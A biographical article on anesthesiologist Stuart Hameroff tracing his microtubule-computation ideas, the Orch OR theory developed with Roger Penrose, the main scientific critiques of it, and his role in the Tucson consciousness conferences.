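# Stuart Hameroff: anesthesiologist, co-author of the Orch OR theory and organizer of consciousness studies

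## Medical training and the first microtubule research, 1965–1992

Stuart Hameroff (born 1947) is an American anesthesiologist who has spent his career at the University of Arizona in Tucson. Outside anesthesiology, he is known mainly for the idea that microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, process information and that consciousness depends on them. In the mid-1990s he and the British physicist Roger Penrose developed this idea into Orch OR, a quantum theory of consciousness that has drawn heavy criticism. He also started the Tucson conferences on consciousness in 1994. His idea about microtubules predates Orch OR by about twenty years and originally involved classical computing.

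### Microtubules and the puzzle of anesthesia

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometers (billionths of a meter) wide. Its wall usually consists of thirteen parallel columns, each made of units of a protein called tubulin joined end to end. Neighboring columns are slightly offset, so the units form a skewed hexagonal lattice in which each one touches six others. Microtubules are part of the cytoskeleton, the mesh of protein filaments that gives a cell its shape. Molecular motors carry cargo along microtubules, and during cell division microtubules form the spindle that pulls the two sets of chromosomes apart. Neurons contain a great many microtubules, which help support and supply their long branches.

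General anesthetics are drugs that reversibly remove consciousness, and how they do it is still in dispute. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton each found that the potency of an anesthetic rises with its solubility in something like olive oil. This was odd because most drugs act through electric charge, by fitting a matching site on a protein. Anesthetics include molecules as different as ether and the inert gas xenon, and solubility in oil seemed to be nearly all they had in common. For decades, the fatty membrane around each neuron seemed the most likely place for them to act. Then, in the early 1980s, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anesthetics act directly on proteins, by settling into small oily pockets inside them, where only weak forces hold them. It remained unclear which proteins matter and why the drugs abolish awareness while sparing much other brain activity.

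### From Pittsburgh to Tucson

Hameroff studied chemistry, physics and mathematics at the University of Pittsburgh from 1965 to 1969, when he received his B.S., according to his CV (University of Arizona, *Biographical Sketch*, 2016). A philosophy of mind course there got him interested in consciousness. He received his M.D. from Hahnemann Medical College in Philadelphia in 1973.

In the preface to his first book, *Ultimate Computing* (1987), Hameroff traces his interest in microtubules to a summer elective in a cancer laboratory in 1972, when he was a third-year medical student. Under the microscope, he watched spindles made of microtubules pull the chromosomes of dividing cells into two matching sets. The spindles were anchored at either end by centrioles, small barrel-shaped structures also made of microtubules. A sorting mistake can leave a cell with the wrong chromosomes and start a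 cancer. His colleagues were interested in the chromosomes because genetic engineering was just beginning, but he wanted to know what guided the machinery that moved them. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’* (2014), a memoir of his research, he adds that he was learning about computers at the same time, including Boolean switching matrices, which are grids of on–off switches wired so that the settings of some determine the settings of others. The microtubule's regular lattice of identical protein units looked to him like such a grid. He says that when he raised the idea at lab meetings, he got "dumbstruck looks and rolling eyes."

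The inference went well beyond the evidence, since precise movement doesn't necessarily require a controller. Cell biologists later explained much of this movement through chemistry. In 1984 Tim Mitchison and Marc Kirschner reported that microtubules keep growing and abruptly shrinking, more or less at random. A microtubule whose tip meets a chromosome can attach and persist while its neighbors fall apart, so a spindle can form without anything in the cell calculating where each microtubule should go.

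Hameroff moved to Arizona for an internship at Tucson Medical Center in 1973–74. There he met Burnell Brown, founding chair of anesthesiology at the university's new medical school, who was looking for residents and told him the pay was good. Brown gave him a 1968 paper by Allison and Nunn showing that anesthetics disassemble microtubules, and said, "If you want to figure out consciousness, study how anaesthetics act." Hameroff's first listed publication appeared in the *American Journal of Chinese Medicine* in 1974, before he had joined any faculty, and proposed a link between microtubules, holography and acupuncture.

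He trained in anesthesiology under Brown and joined the Arizona faculty as an instructor in 1977. The rest of his early career was conventional. According to the University of Arizona sketch, he became an assistant professor in 1978, received board certification in 1979, directed the pain clinic from 1979 to 1985, and became an associate professor with tenure in 1984 and a full professor in 1995. Much of his published work was also conventional. In the early 1980s he worked on injections for muscular pain, ventilators that deliver small, rapid jets of air, and a controlled study of the antidepressant doxepin in patients with chronic pain and depression.

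Later in the decade he turned to surgical monitors. He worked with the engineer Richard Watt and others to find signs of anesthetic depth in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and in 1990 the group tried using an artificial neural network for this. They also designed "smart alarms" that combined readings from several monitors to detect real emergencies and reduce false alarms, and published the main paper on them in 1991. By then Hameroff was telling artificial intelligence researchers that artificial neural networks leave out most of what a neuron does.

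Hameroff also worked with Watt on more speculative research, including a 1983 experiment on anesthetics that used no living tissue. They released anesthetics into a chamber containing a corona discharge, a glow of mobile electrons in a gas, and found that more potent anesthetics damped the discharge more strongly. They suggested that anesthetics might likewise restrict the movement of electrons in the oily pockets of brain proteins. But anesthetic potency also correlates with solubility in oil, so any other property that goes along with that solubility will correlate with potency too. The experiment therefore could not show which of these properties produces anesthesia in the brain.

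### A computer made of tubulin

Hameroff and Watt published the comparison from medical school in *Information processing in microtubules* (1982), in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. They proposed that signals pass among the tubulin units in a "computer-like" way, and that this might account for the beating of cilia (the hairlike structures that many cells use to move), the transport of material along nerve fibers, and conscious awareness. They offered switching matrices, transistor circuits, magnetic bubble memory, acoustic resonators and holograms as models. These analogies liken microtubules to hardware but don't explain how they would work.

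In *Cellular automata in cytoskeletal lattices*, Smith, Watt and Hameroff (1984) modeled the microtubule as a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that are each in one of a few states. At each time step, every unit changes state according to a fixed rule based on its neighbors' states. These local changes can produce patterns that travel across the grid, collide and form new patterns.

In their hypothesis, as later refined, a tubulin unit can take more than one shape, each with a different arrangement of electric charge, or dipole. If one state represents 0 and the other 1, the unit stores a bit. Dipoles attract and repel each other, so each unit's state affects the six around it, and the geometry of the lattice determines how strongly each neighbor counts. These interactions provide the rule for updating each unit. If the units update together, a change at one point spreads to its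 neighbors and then to theirs, so that a pattern of shapes moves along the tube.

Proteins in warm water jostle at random, so an automaton of this kind needs a clock to make them change state together. Hameroff took one from the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who had argued from 1968 onward that dipoles sharing a common geometry and voltage would oscillate in unison if supplied with energy. On this basis, Smith and his co-authors assumed a time step of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Fröhlich had mainly had membrane proteins in mind, but Hameroff says he persuaded Fröhlich that microtubules were worthy candidates when they met in Stuttgart in 1986. Hameroff adds that he only appreciated years later that Fröhlich's effect was a quantum one. In *Quantum Coherence in Microtubules*, Hameroff (1994) acknowledges a calculation by Clarke, for a layered sheet of dipoles, that cast doubt on whether such a state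 could arise in biology at all. He answered that a cylinder surrounded by ordered water might behave differently from a flat sheet, which is possible but not a measured result.

A neuron can use a pattern moving along a microtubule only if something can write the pattern and something can read it. For this, the models included microtubule-associated proteins, or MAPs, which link one microtubule to the next. Hameroff, Dayhoff and Koruga's *Cytoskeletal conformational automata* (1992) describes the full loop. A signal arrives at a synapse, chemical messengers inside the cell carry it to the cytoskeleton, and the pattern on the microtubules changes. The new pattern alters where the MAPs attach, which reshapes the neuron and adjusts its synapses. On this account, learning happens first inside the cell and causes the change in synaptic strength that neuroscientists record.

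### What the simulations assumed

Hameroff produced his most developed simulations with the Danish physicist Steen Rasmussen. In *Emergent computation in microtubule model networks* (1989), Rasmussen, Karampurwala and colleagues modeled several parallel microtubules connected by bridges of the microtubule-associated protein MAP2. The bridges passed activity between tubes and let in signals from the cell membrane. The programmers could optimize the arrangement of the bridges, much as one adjusts the connections in an artificial neural network. A fuller version appeared in the journal *Physica D* in 1990. The same year, in *Adaptive behavior in sub-neural microtubule automata*, Hameroff, Karampurwala and Rasmussen presented the coupling between neighboring units as the source of the computational patterns. In these simulations, patterns of dipole states performed computations and could "learn,"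 a word Hameroff himself put in quotation marks. One sequence that he reprinted in 2014 shows patterns winding around the tube and producing a new, vertical one.

These results came from a computer simulation that had the two-state units, the coupling strength, the shared clock and the transmitting bridges built in. It is not surprising that such a system can compute, since Conway's Game of Life, a two-state automaton with a few short rules, can in principle carry out any computation. The simulations therefore show only that a network of microtubules could process information if tubulin units switch and influence each other in this way. By 1992, no laboratory had established whether real tubulin does so. Hameroff was meanwhile looking for physical mechanisms. In 1990–91 he held a National Science Foundation grant with the Arizona mathematician Alwyn Scott to study solitons, waves that keep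 their shape as they travel, in biological molecules.

### *Ultimate Computing*

Hameroff's 1987 book placed the microtubule work in a broader account that ran from the origin of life to the future of the mind. Its premise is that the cytoskeleton is the cell's nervous system. Hameroff argued that DNA holds the cell's long-term plans and membranes handle events at its surface, but that biology had no candidate for what controls the interior from moment to moment. He proposed the cytoskeleton because it reaches everywhere in the cell and takes part in growth, division and transport. If he was right, the basic level of cognition lies within nerve cells rather than in the connections between them.

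Hameroff's favorite example was the paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. It swims, mates, finds food, avoids obstacles and, by some reports, learns, all without synapses. Decades earlier, the physiologist Charles Sherrington had suggested that the cytoskeleton might serve such organisms in place of nerves. The paramecium shows that complicated behavior doesn't require a network of neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that microtubules control that behavior. When a paramecium bumps into something, an electrical signal in its outer membrane lets in calcium, which reverses the beat of the cilia and makes the organism back away. The cilia contain microtubules, but conventional neuroscience already included membrane signals of this kind.

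The argument that annoyed people in artificial intelligence was a multiplication. The usual estimate of the brain's capacity took 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ synapses each, switching 100 times a second, and arrived at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Some in the field held that a computer of that speed would do whatever a brain does. Hameroff, restating his 1980s figures in 2014, counted tubulins instead:

10⁹ tubulins per neuron × 10⁷ switches per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second, in one neuron.

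Hameroff estimated that a single brain cell had as much processing capacity as others attributed to the whole brain, and that the brain could perform 10²⁷ operations per second. He told AI researchers to simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain.

The tubulin count is better supported than the switching rate. Biochemists can extract and weigh tubulin, a protein, so even a rough count per neuron is based on measurements. The switching rate came from Fröhlich's theory, with no measurements behind it, and it varied within Hameroff's own work. The time steps in the 1984 paper correspond to 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ switches per second, which would raise the total a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. Multiplying the two factors also treats every flip as an operation that the neuron uses. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so 10²⁷ erasures a second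 would give off about three million watts, while the brain runs on about twenty. The figure could be right only if nearly all the switching were reversible and erased nothing, but ordinary automaton rules are not reversible.

Hameroff was open about how little had been tested. In his preface, he conceded that existing instruments could not quite detect the movements of cytoskeletal proteins. He called himself an expert in none of the dozen disciplines involved "but a dabbler in all," and wrote that the book "flings metaphors at the truth." He hoped that nanotechnology, the engineering of things a few billionths of a meter across, would let scientists watch the cytoskeleton at work, decode its signals and connect it to machines. According to Singularity Weblog, he ends the book by imagining large arrays of microtubules into which people could download their consciousness to preserve it.

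Between 1988 and 1991, Hameroff and a group of Arizona colleagues used the scanning tunneling microscope, then only a few years old, to study biological molecules. The microscope moves a very fine metal tip across a surface and records the tiny electric current that crosses the gap, which can reveal single atoms. The group started with collagen and membrane lipids, then moved on to microtubules and the tougher filaments of the cytoskeleton. In 1989 they reported observing microtubules directly and published a paper on keeping them stable enough to image. The microscope could show the microtubule lattice, which nobody doubted, but it scanned line by line, far too slowly to detect the proposed switching, in which a protein would change shape in a ten-millionth of a second.

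Another objection bothered him more. He recalls someone telling him that even if microtubules did perform all this computation, it would not explain why there is any feeling, such as love or pain. More operations per second would not explain it either, and he had no answer.

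## The collaboration with Roger Penrose and the dispute over Orch OR, 1992–2006

The person who raised that objection also recommended Roger Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Penrose was Rouse Ball professor of mathematics at Oxford and well known for his work on black holes. He argued in the book that no computer could reproduce human understanding, and concluded that the brain must use physics nobody had yet worked out, at the point where quantum mechanics meets gravity. Hameroff thought Penrose was right, even though the argument counted against both artificial intelligence and his own decade of work describing the neuron as a computer of enormous capacity.

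In his 2014 memoir, Hameroff recalls that Penrose had a physical process that might produce consciousness but couldn't say where in the brain it took place, while Hameroff had a structure, the microtubule, but no such process. Hameroff wrote to Penrose, enclosed some articles and mentioned that he would be in Britain. In the autumn of 1992 they talked for several hours in Penrose's Oxford office, where Penrose asked about the spiral geometry of the microtubule lattice. Two weeks later a friend told Hameroff that Penrose had been talking about microtubules at a conference in Cambridge.

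### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's reasons for wanting new physics came from mathematical logic, and Hameroff had no part in them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For a system F that can express basic arithmetic, he showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement." If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

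Penrose applied this to mathematicians. Suppose some program F produces all the mathematics that people can in principle establish. A mathematician can follow Gödel's construction and see that G(F) is true, but F cannot prove it, so F does not produce everything people can establish. The same reasoning applies to any other program. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961.

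The standard objection is that Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To know that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F is the program behind human reasoning, this means knowing that human reasoning is consistent, and people have no guarantee that it is. Gottlob Frege thought his system for arithmetic was sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. A computer could likewise do good mathematics without being able to certify its own consistency.

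Penrose replied in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he was concerned with what they accept on careful reflection. He also found it implausible that evolution had given us a sound procedure for advanced mathematics that we could never recognize as sound, but his argument required him to show that this was impossible. Most logicians who have written about Penrose's argument reject it.

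### Superposition, collapse and gravity

If |A⟩ and |B⟩ are two possible states of a particle, such as two positions, then quantum mechanics also allows the superposition w|A⟩ + z|B⟩, where w and z are complex numbers. The two alternatives can interfere with each other like waves, and experiments detect the interference. Left alone, the superposition changes smoothly and predictably. Someone who measures the particle finds only one alternative, A with probability |w|² or B with probability |z|². Physicists call this change collapse, or reduction, and they disagree about whether it really happens and, if so, what causes it.

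In decoherence, by contrast, a water molecule might bounce off the particle, and the molecule's path afterward would depend on where the particle was. The combined state becomes w|A⟩|P⟩ + z|B⟩|Q⟩, where P and Q are two states of the surroundings, and nobody can detect interference by examining the particle alone anymore. Decoherence doesn't by itself select A or B, but it prevents the particle from contributing further to a quantum computation.

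Penrose proposed that gravity causes collapse. In general relativity, mass curves spacetime, so an object in two places at once implies two different curvatures at once. He argued that this situation is unstable and ends by itself, with no observer, after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the lifetime of the superposition and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, roughly the energy needed to pull apart two overlapping copies of the object against their mutual gravity. In *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?* (1998), Hameroff puts the lifetime of a single isolated atom in superposition at a million years, while anything the size of a cat would collapse at once.

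The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had arrived at a similar formula in the 1980s, with random outcomes and no connection to minds. Penrose linked objective reduction to minds by elimination. He argued that known physics contains smooth evolution, which a computer can calculate, and random collapse, which is no better a basis for understanding. If understanding is neither, then objective reduction is the remaining place to look for it. Even a reader who accepts the Gödel argument can reject this step, because nothing in the formula is non-computable. In the 1996 account of the theory, the odds of the two outcomes are still |w|² to |z|², as in ordinary quantum mechanics. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that some unrecognized mathematical order may lie behind the choice, but they don't supply one.

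### How Orch OR works

After the first Tucson conference in April 1994, Hameroff and Penrose traveled to the Grand Canyon and worked out how to join their ideas. Hameroff suggested that MAPs, the proteins that link microtubules, also tune the microtubules' quantum states, like frets on a guitar. When Penrose asked what they should call the process, Hameroff proposed "orchestration." In a paper of his own that summer, Hameroff still treated consciousness as something that emerges from physical systems. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose named microtubules as a likely site for objective reduction, but only in general terms.

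Two years later, Hameroff and Penrose published the main statement of the theory, *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (1996). It begins with the two-state tubulin of Hameroff's automaton models. Each tubulin has an oily pocket containing a mobile electron, whose position corresponds to the protein's shape. Since an electron can be in a superposition of two positions, they propose that the whole protein can be in a superposition of two shapes. These superpositions then link up across many tubulins and neurons, held together by Fröhlich's synchronized oscillations. While this lasts, the tubulins work as a quantum computer, exploring many combinations of states in parallel. Hameroff and Penrose identify this phase with processing that is not yet conscious.

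The superposition has to stay isolated, because any collapse triggered by random disturbances from its surroundings would also be random. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that layers of ordered water around the microtubule, its hollow core, or a gel in the surrounding cell fluid might shield it. The MAPs are a problem because they connect the microtubule to its surroundings. They therefore assume that MAPs attach only at tubulins outside the superposition. These attachment points stay fixed, like the nodes on a vibrating string, and so limit the patterns that can form on the rest of the lattice.

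Once enough tubulins have been in superposition for long enough, the system reaches Penrose's threshold and collapses. Every tubulin settles into one shape, and that instant is a conscious moment. The resulting pattern then runs as an ordinary automaton and acts on the synapses, as in Hameroff's earlier models, while the next superposition builds up. A rapid series of collapses makes up the stream of consciousness. In his 1998 paper, Hameroff gives the example of someone reading a menu. Shrimp, sushi and pasta coexist in superposition until the collapse, when the person decides on sushi.

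The quantum mechanism alone doesn't explain why a collapse should involve feeling. Hameroff credits Penrose with the idea that each objective reduction is a moment of experience. In *Conscious events as orchestrated space-time selections* (1996), the two also proposed that the raw ingredients of experience belong to the fine structure of spacetime, which an Orch OR event selects from. They found a precedent in the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that the world consists of "occasions of experience." This view was very different from the emergence that Hameroff had favored in 1994. It answers the question about love and pain that had stumped him, but only by assuming that something like experience is already part of physics.

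### The numbers

At the Grand Canyon, Penrose supplied the equations and Hameroff worked out the numbers. For a conscious moment lasting 25 milliseconds, which matches the brain's 40-cycles-per-second electrical rhythm, the formula gives

E_G ≈ ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s) ÷ (0.025 s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules.

To convert this into a number of tubulins, they needed the self-energy of one tubulin displaced from itself. The 1996 paper tries three ways of picturing the protein, for a slower collapse after 500 milliseconds. If each half of the tubulin is a smooth ball that shifts by 0.2 nanometers, the collapse requires 6 × 10¹³ tubulins. If the protein is a cluster of carbon nuclei, each of which moves completely clear of its old position, 10⁹ are enough. Separate protons and neutrons would require 5 × 10⁹. They chose the nuclei, which have the largest self-energy and would therefore trigger the earliest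 collapse. A 25-millisecond event is twenty times shorter, so it needs twenty times the energy, or 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. (They rounded as they went. The same inputs without rounding give about 4 × 10¹⁰, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Hameroff then converted the number of tubulins into a number of neurons and got about 20,000. He told Penrose that this was in the range others had proposed for the groups of neurons behind a conscious experience, and he took it as a good sign. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because nobody had measured the share of tubulins in superposition and he could choose it freely. A different choice would have given a few hundred neurons or a few million. In 1998 he assumed 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, with 10 percent in superposition. In the memoir he has 10⁹ per neuron, with 0.1 percent in superposition, which also gives 20,000 neurons.

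The E_G of a 25-millisecond event is also tiny, about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hameroff raised the mismatch himself in 1998, though he gave the energy of the event as 10⁻²⁸ joules, more than twenty thousand times what the formula yields. The comparison shows how well the microtubules would have to keep heat from disturbing them, but it doesn't refute the theory, because E_G sets how long a superposition lasts and doesn't have to exceed the thermal energy.

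### Grush and Churchland

The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the theory before Penrose and Hameroff had published a full account of it. By Hameroff's account, the two philosophers ranked it with "one-in-a-gazillion caterpillar-with-hookah hypotheses." "Gaps in Penrose's Toilings," their 1995 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, drew on what Penrose and Hameroff had put online and said at conferences. The first half disputed the use of Gödel's theorem. The second half disputed Hameroff's biology, and argued that if consciousness depended on microtubules, people who take colchicine, a gout drug that breaks down microtubules, should lose consciousness, but they don't.

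The journal gave the pair two weeks to reply. In "Gaps? What Gaps?" (1995), Penrose and Hameroff called their critics' arguments misleading and in places factually wrong. Penrose answered on logic and physics, and Hameroff on biology. Hameroff argued that colchicine doesn't cross from the blood into the brain, and that it caused serious impairment when experimenters injected it directly into animals' brains. He added that the drug affects microtubules that are constantly assembling and disassembling, whereas those in neurons are unusually stable.

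The first point answers the objection based on gout patients, since a drug that never reaches the brain can't show what the brain needs. But the injections don't help Orch OR much, because microtubules do ordinary work in neurons, and damaging them would impair learning and memory on any theory. The damage also doesn't fit easily with the claim that colchicine leaves stable brain microtubules alone.

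More broadly, Churchland complained that the theory explained very little. In *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, her side of a magazine debate with Hameroff and Penrose, she praised their boldness but preferred to bet on cognitive neuroscience. She asked how quantum coherence in microtubules would help to explain phenomena such as memory or hallucinations, and wrote in Times Higher Education that it had about as much explanatory power as "pixie dust in the synapses". In their contribution, Hameroff and Penrose conceded that the model depended on unproven assumptions, but argued that it had the advantage of being specific and addressing experience directly. The model was specific enough for a physicist to challenge it with a calculation.

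### Tegmark's calculation and the reply

Penrose himself doubted whether superpositions could survive in a warm cell. When he raised this with Hameroff on a houseboat trip in 1996, Hameroff suggested that Fröhlich's oscillations, deep in tubulin's oily pockets, would be shielded from disturbance. Neither had calculated how long that protection would last.

Max Tegmark, then a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, calculated how quickly quantum superpositions would break down in the brain in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), which appeared in *Physical Review E* in 2000. He explained the difficulty of preserving them with the example of a speck of matter in a jar of water. Friction takes many collisions to slow the speck down, but a single collision with a water molecule is enough to destroy a superposition of two places a centimeter apart.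 An object can therefore keep its energy for a long time and still lose its quantum behavior almost immediately.

For microtubules, he considered a kink, a moving boundary between regions of opposite electrical polarization, in a superposition of two places along the tube. He estimated how fast the electric pull of one nearby ion would destroy it:

τ_dec ≈ 4πε₀ a³√(mkT) / (N q² s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of elementary charges on the kink, q the size of each charge, s the separation between the two places, and ε₀ the constant that sets the strength of electric forces in a vacuum. With about a thousand charges and a separation of at least 24 nanometers, the width of the tube, he got about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Orch OR needed 25 milliseconds, about 250 billion times longer. He also estimated 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of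 firing and not firing, but Orch OR has never involved superpositions of that kind.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, which circulated in 2000 and appeared in the same journal in 2002. They objected that Tegmark had analyzed a model nobody held, because Orch OR puts the shape of each tubulin in superposition and has no traveling kink. They kept his general method but changed three inputs. They reduced the separation from 24 nanometers to the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times smaller. They replaced the thousand bare charges with tubulin's dipole, arguing that ions in the cell fluid cancel out bare charges within about a nanometer. They also included a factor of ten because the surrounding water weakens electric forces. They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

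That is a large improvement, but still 250 to 2,500 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues proposed that a gel of the protein actin could shield microtubules. If the gel surrounds a bundle of microtubules and orders the water there, they argued, the nearest disruptive ion might be ten times farther away, and coherence might last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. That range includes 25 milliseconds, but the shielding is an assumption. Cells do form actin gels, but these are mostly water with ions dissolved in it, and nobody had shown that they protect a quantum state.

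The change in separation, which contributes most of the improvement, is also questionable. In the 1996 calculation, tubulin's mass moves 0.2 nanometers, tens of thousands of times the width of a nucleus. A nucleus that moves that far has separated from its old position, which is all that Penrose's formula requires, but the surroundings respond to the full distance. With a separation of 0.2 nanometers, the revised formula gives a coherence time of a few billionths of a second at most. Hameroff has since said that the theory requires only nuclear-scale movement and that early drawings of tubulin flexing were unintentionally misleading.

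Hagan and colleagues also objected that, because temperature is in the numerator of Tegmark's formula, cooling a microtubule would make decoherence faster, whereas real quantum devices work better in the cold. Rosa and Faber (2004), in *Quantum Models of Mind*, pointed out that the formula is an approximation for warm surroundings, so its failure near absolute zero doesn't show that it fails at body temperature. They proposed that a quantum theory of the brain should drop Orch OR's gravitational collapse and use ordinary decoherence instead.

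Other physicists differed on how much Tegmark had settled. A 2005 paper, *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics*, treats rapid decoherence as much better established for whole neurons than for microtubules. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) accepts both of his estimates as conservative and considers large-scale coherence in the brain very implausible. Tegmark had also argued that, whatever the details of microtubules, even a well-protected quantum system decoheres once it exchanges information with neurons, which it must do to affect thought. Hameroff's answer was that microtubules alternate between computing in isolation and communicating, because the gel described in his 1998 paper forms and dissolves about forty times a second. Chemists had observed some actin gels cycling that fast, but had not observed a superposition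 inside one.

### Koch and Hepp

In a 2006 essay in *Nature*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp asked whether warm tissue in constant contact with its surroundings shows any large-scale quantum behavior, and whether such behavior would be useful to a brain. They adapted Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. In their version, an observer sees the cat with one eye while the other eye receives a stream of changing images, which can keep the observer from being aware of the cat. If consciousness causes collapse, the cat's fate should depend on which image the observer notices. Koch and Hepp thought it far more likely that the superposition would end when light from the cat reached the retina, well before any conscious perception.

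Hameroff called the paper "silly" and the puzzle a trick question. In Orch OR, collapse produces the conscious moment, so the observer's awareness has no effect on the cat. A cat is also far too heavy to stay in superposition. He put the superposition's lifetime at less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Penrose's formula gives about 10⁻²⁷ seconds for a ten-kilogram body displaced by its own width, which is still much too short to observe. Hameroff's reply rebuts the thought experiment, which was aimed at an older idea about observers, but it leaves Koch and Hepp's more general question open, since by 2006 nobody had observed a superposition of tubulin states in a neuron or a test tube.

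Koch and Hameroff also disagreed about where in the neuron consciousness arises. Koch thought that it depends on spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send down their long output fibers. Hameroff placed it earlier, in the microtubules of the cell body and the branching dendrites, where a neuron combines its inputs, and he thought spikes sent out the result. He made the same argument in response to Abninder Litt, Chris Eliasmith and three colleagues, who claimed in 2006 that ordinary neural computation was enough to explain the mind. In his reply the following year, *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer*, he kept their network of neurons and put Orch OR in its input layer, in dendrites joined by gap junctions, tiny channels that connect neighboring cells directly.

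## The Tucson conferences and the Center for Consciousness Studies, 1994–2026

Before Orch OR had a name, Hameroff was organizing a conference on consciousness with Alfred Kaszniak, a neuropsychologist at Arizona, and Alwyn Scott, the mathematician who had studied solitons with him. The conference, "Toward a Science of Consciousness", opened in April 1994 at the university's medical center in Tucson and drew about 300 people.

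Consciousness was just becoming a respectable subject in 1994. Behaviorism had dominated psychology for decades and limited it to what an observer could measure from outside. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had begun looking for the brain activity that accompanies awareness, but neuroscientists like them rarely went to the same meetings as philosophers or physicists. The Tucson organizers put all three groups on one program and included subjects that most scientists avoided. Nixon (2017), in *The Legacy Conference*, recalls main sessions that year on psychedelic drugs, transpersonal psychology (the study of spiritual experience) and parapsychology (the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy).

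### The hard problem

The best-known talk came from David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher in his twenties. He started with what he called the easy problems, such as how the brain tells one stimulus from another, combines information, directs attention, controls behavior and reports on its own states. They are easy only in the sense that researchers know what would solve them, which is finding the mechanism that performs each function. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. Someone could explain every step between light reaching a person's eye and the person saying "red" without explaining why the person experiences the color at all. Chalmers suggested that experience might be a basic feature of the world, as mass and charge are, with its own laws connecting it to physical processes.

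Hameroff later recalled that the talks before Chalmers's were dull and that Chalmers woke everyone up. Koch was not persuaded. According to the journalist John Horgan, who covered the meeting, Koch went up to Chalmers at a reception and asked why he didn't just say that the Holy Ghost comes down and makes the brain conscious. Patricia Churchland objected in 1996 that nobody can tell in advance which problems are the hard ones. Many people once wrongly thought, for example, that chemistry could never explain life.

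In the talk, Chalmers named the objection that had stumped Hameroff in the 1980s. In 1996, Hameroff and Penrose proposed an answer along the lines Chalmers had suggested.

### A center with little money

The conference became a series, held in Tucson in even-numbered years and abroad in most odd-numbered ones. In 2016 the organizers dropped "Toward" from the name, making it The Science of Consciousness (TSC). MIT Press published three volumes of papers from the early Tucson meetings. Hameroff, Kaszniak and Scott edited the first two (1996 and 1998), and Chalmers replaced Scott for the third (1999).

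In 1998, the three original organizers founded the Center for Consciousness Studies (CCS) at Arizona with $1.4 million from the Fetzer Institute, a Michigan foundation interested in spirituality. Hameroff became associate director in 1999. In 2003 he became an emeritus professor of anesthesiology and psychology, though he continued to practice medicine for many years. He became the center's director in 2004, after Kaszniak and then Chalmers.

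From then on, the center had to support itself. It moved into the anesthesiology department and, according to the University of Arizona biographical sketch of 2016, had run since 2004 "entirely on conference registration fees and small grants." It also used some of this money to support research. On the registration page for the University of Arizona's *The Science of CONSCIOUSNESS Conference*, planned for April 2026, a standard place cost $550, a student place $450 and an exhibitor's package $2,500. Nixon names the Dayalbagh Educational Institute, an Indian university with ties to a religious movement, as a major sponsor in 2017, when it also ran its own forum on the program.

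The center relied on registration fees, so it needed a program that would attract a crowd, and many of the paying attendees were not scientists. Qualia Computing's *Reflections on The Science of Consciousness Conference 2024* (2024), an enthusiastic attendee's account, describes an audience of specialists in fields from physics to philosophy and a significant share of people who practice meditation, yoga and "energy work."

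### The dispute over standards

Hameroff's own public appearances had already raised doubts about his judgment. In 2004 he appeared as an expert in *What the Bleep Do We Know!?*, a film that combines interviews with a story about a photographer to suggest that thought shapes physical reality. The three directors were students of JZ Knight, who appears in the film and says she channels a 35,000-year-old warrior. David Albert, a philosopher of physics, complained that the editing made him seem to support ideas he rejects. Many viewers first encountered Hameroff through the film, although he was not responsible for its message and Orch OR does not claim that thought shapes outside objects.

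Two years later he spoke at Beyond Belief, a meeting on science and religion at the Salk Institute in California, where the physicist Lawrence Krauss publicly rejected his use of quantum mechanics. Hameroff also worked with Deepak Chopra, the physician and best-selling author on alternative medicine, who became a regular at TSC. In 2017 Chopra was the only presenter of a workshop on brain biology.

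Complaints about the conference grew after the 2016 meeting in Tucson. George Johnson, in the *New York Times*, called it a carnival of the mind, with pseudoscience next to sober sessions. Horgan, back for the first time since 1994, thought it had become more "woo," a mocking word for mystical or unscientific ideas. In a harsher 2018 article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Tom Bartlett called the conference "more or less the Stuart Show" because Hameroff decided who would speak. He reported that some researchers thought it was seriously damaging their field and should end. Chalmers had helped organize it for years but had stepped back as it moved away from the scientific mainstream.

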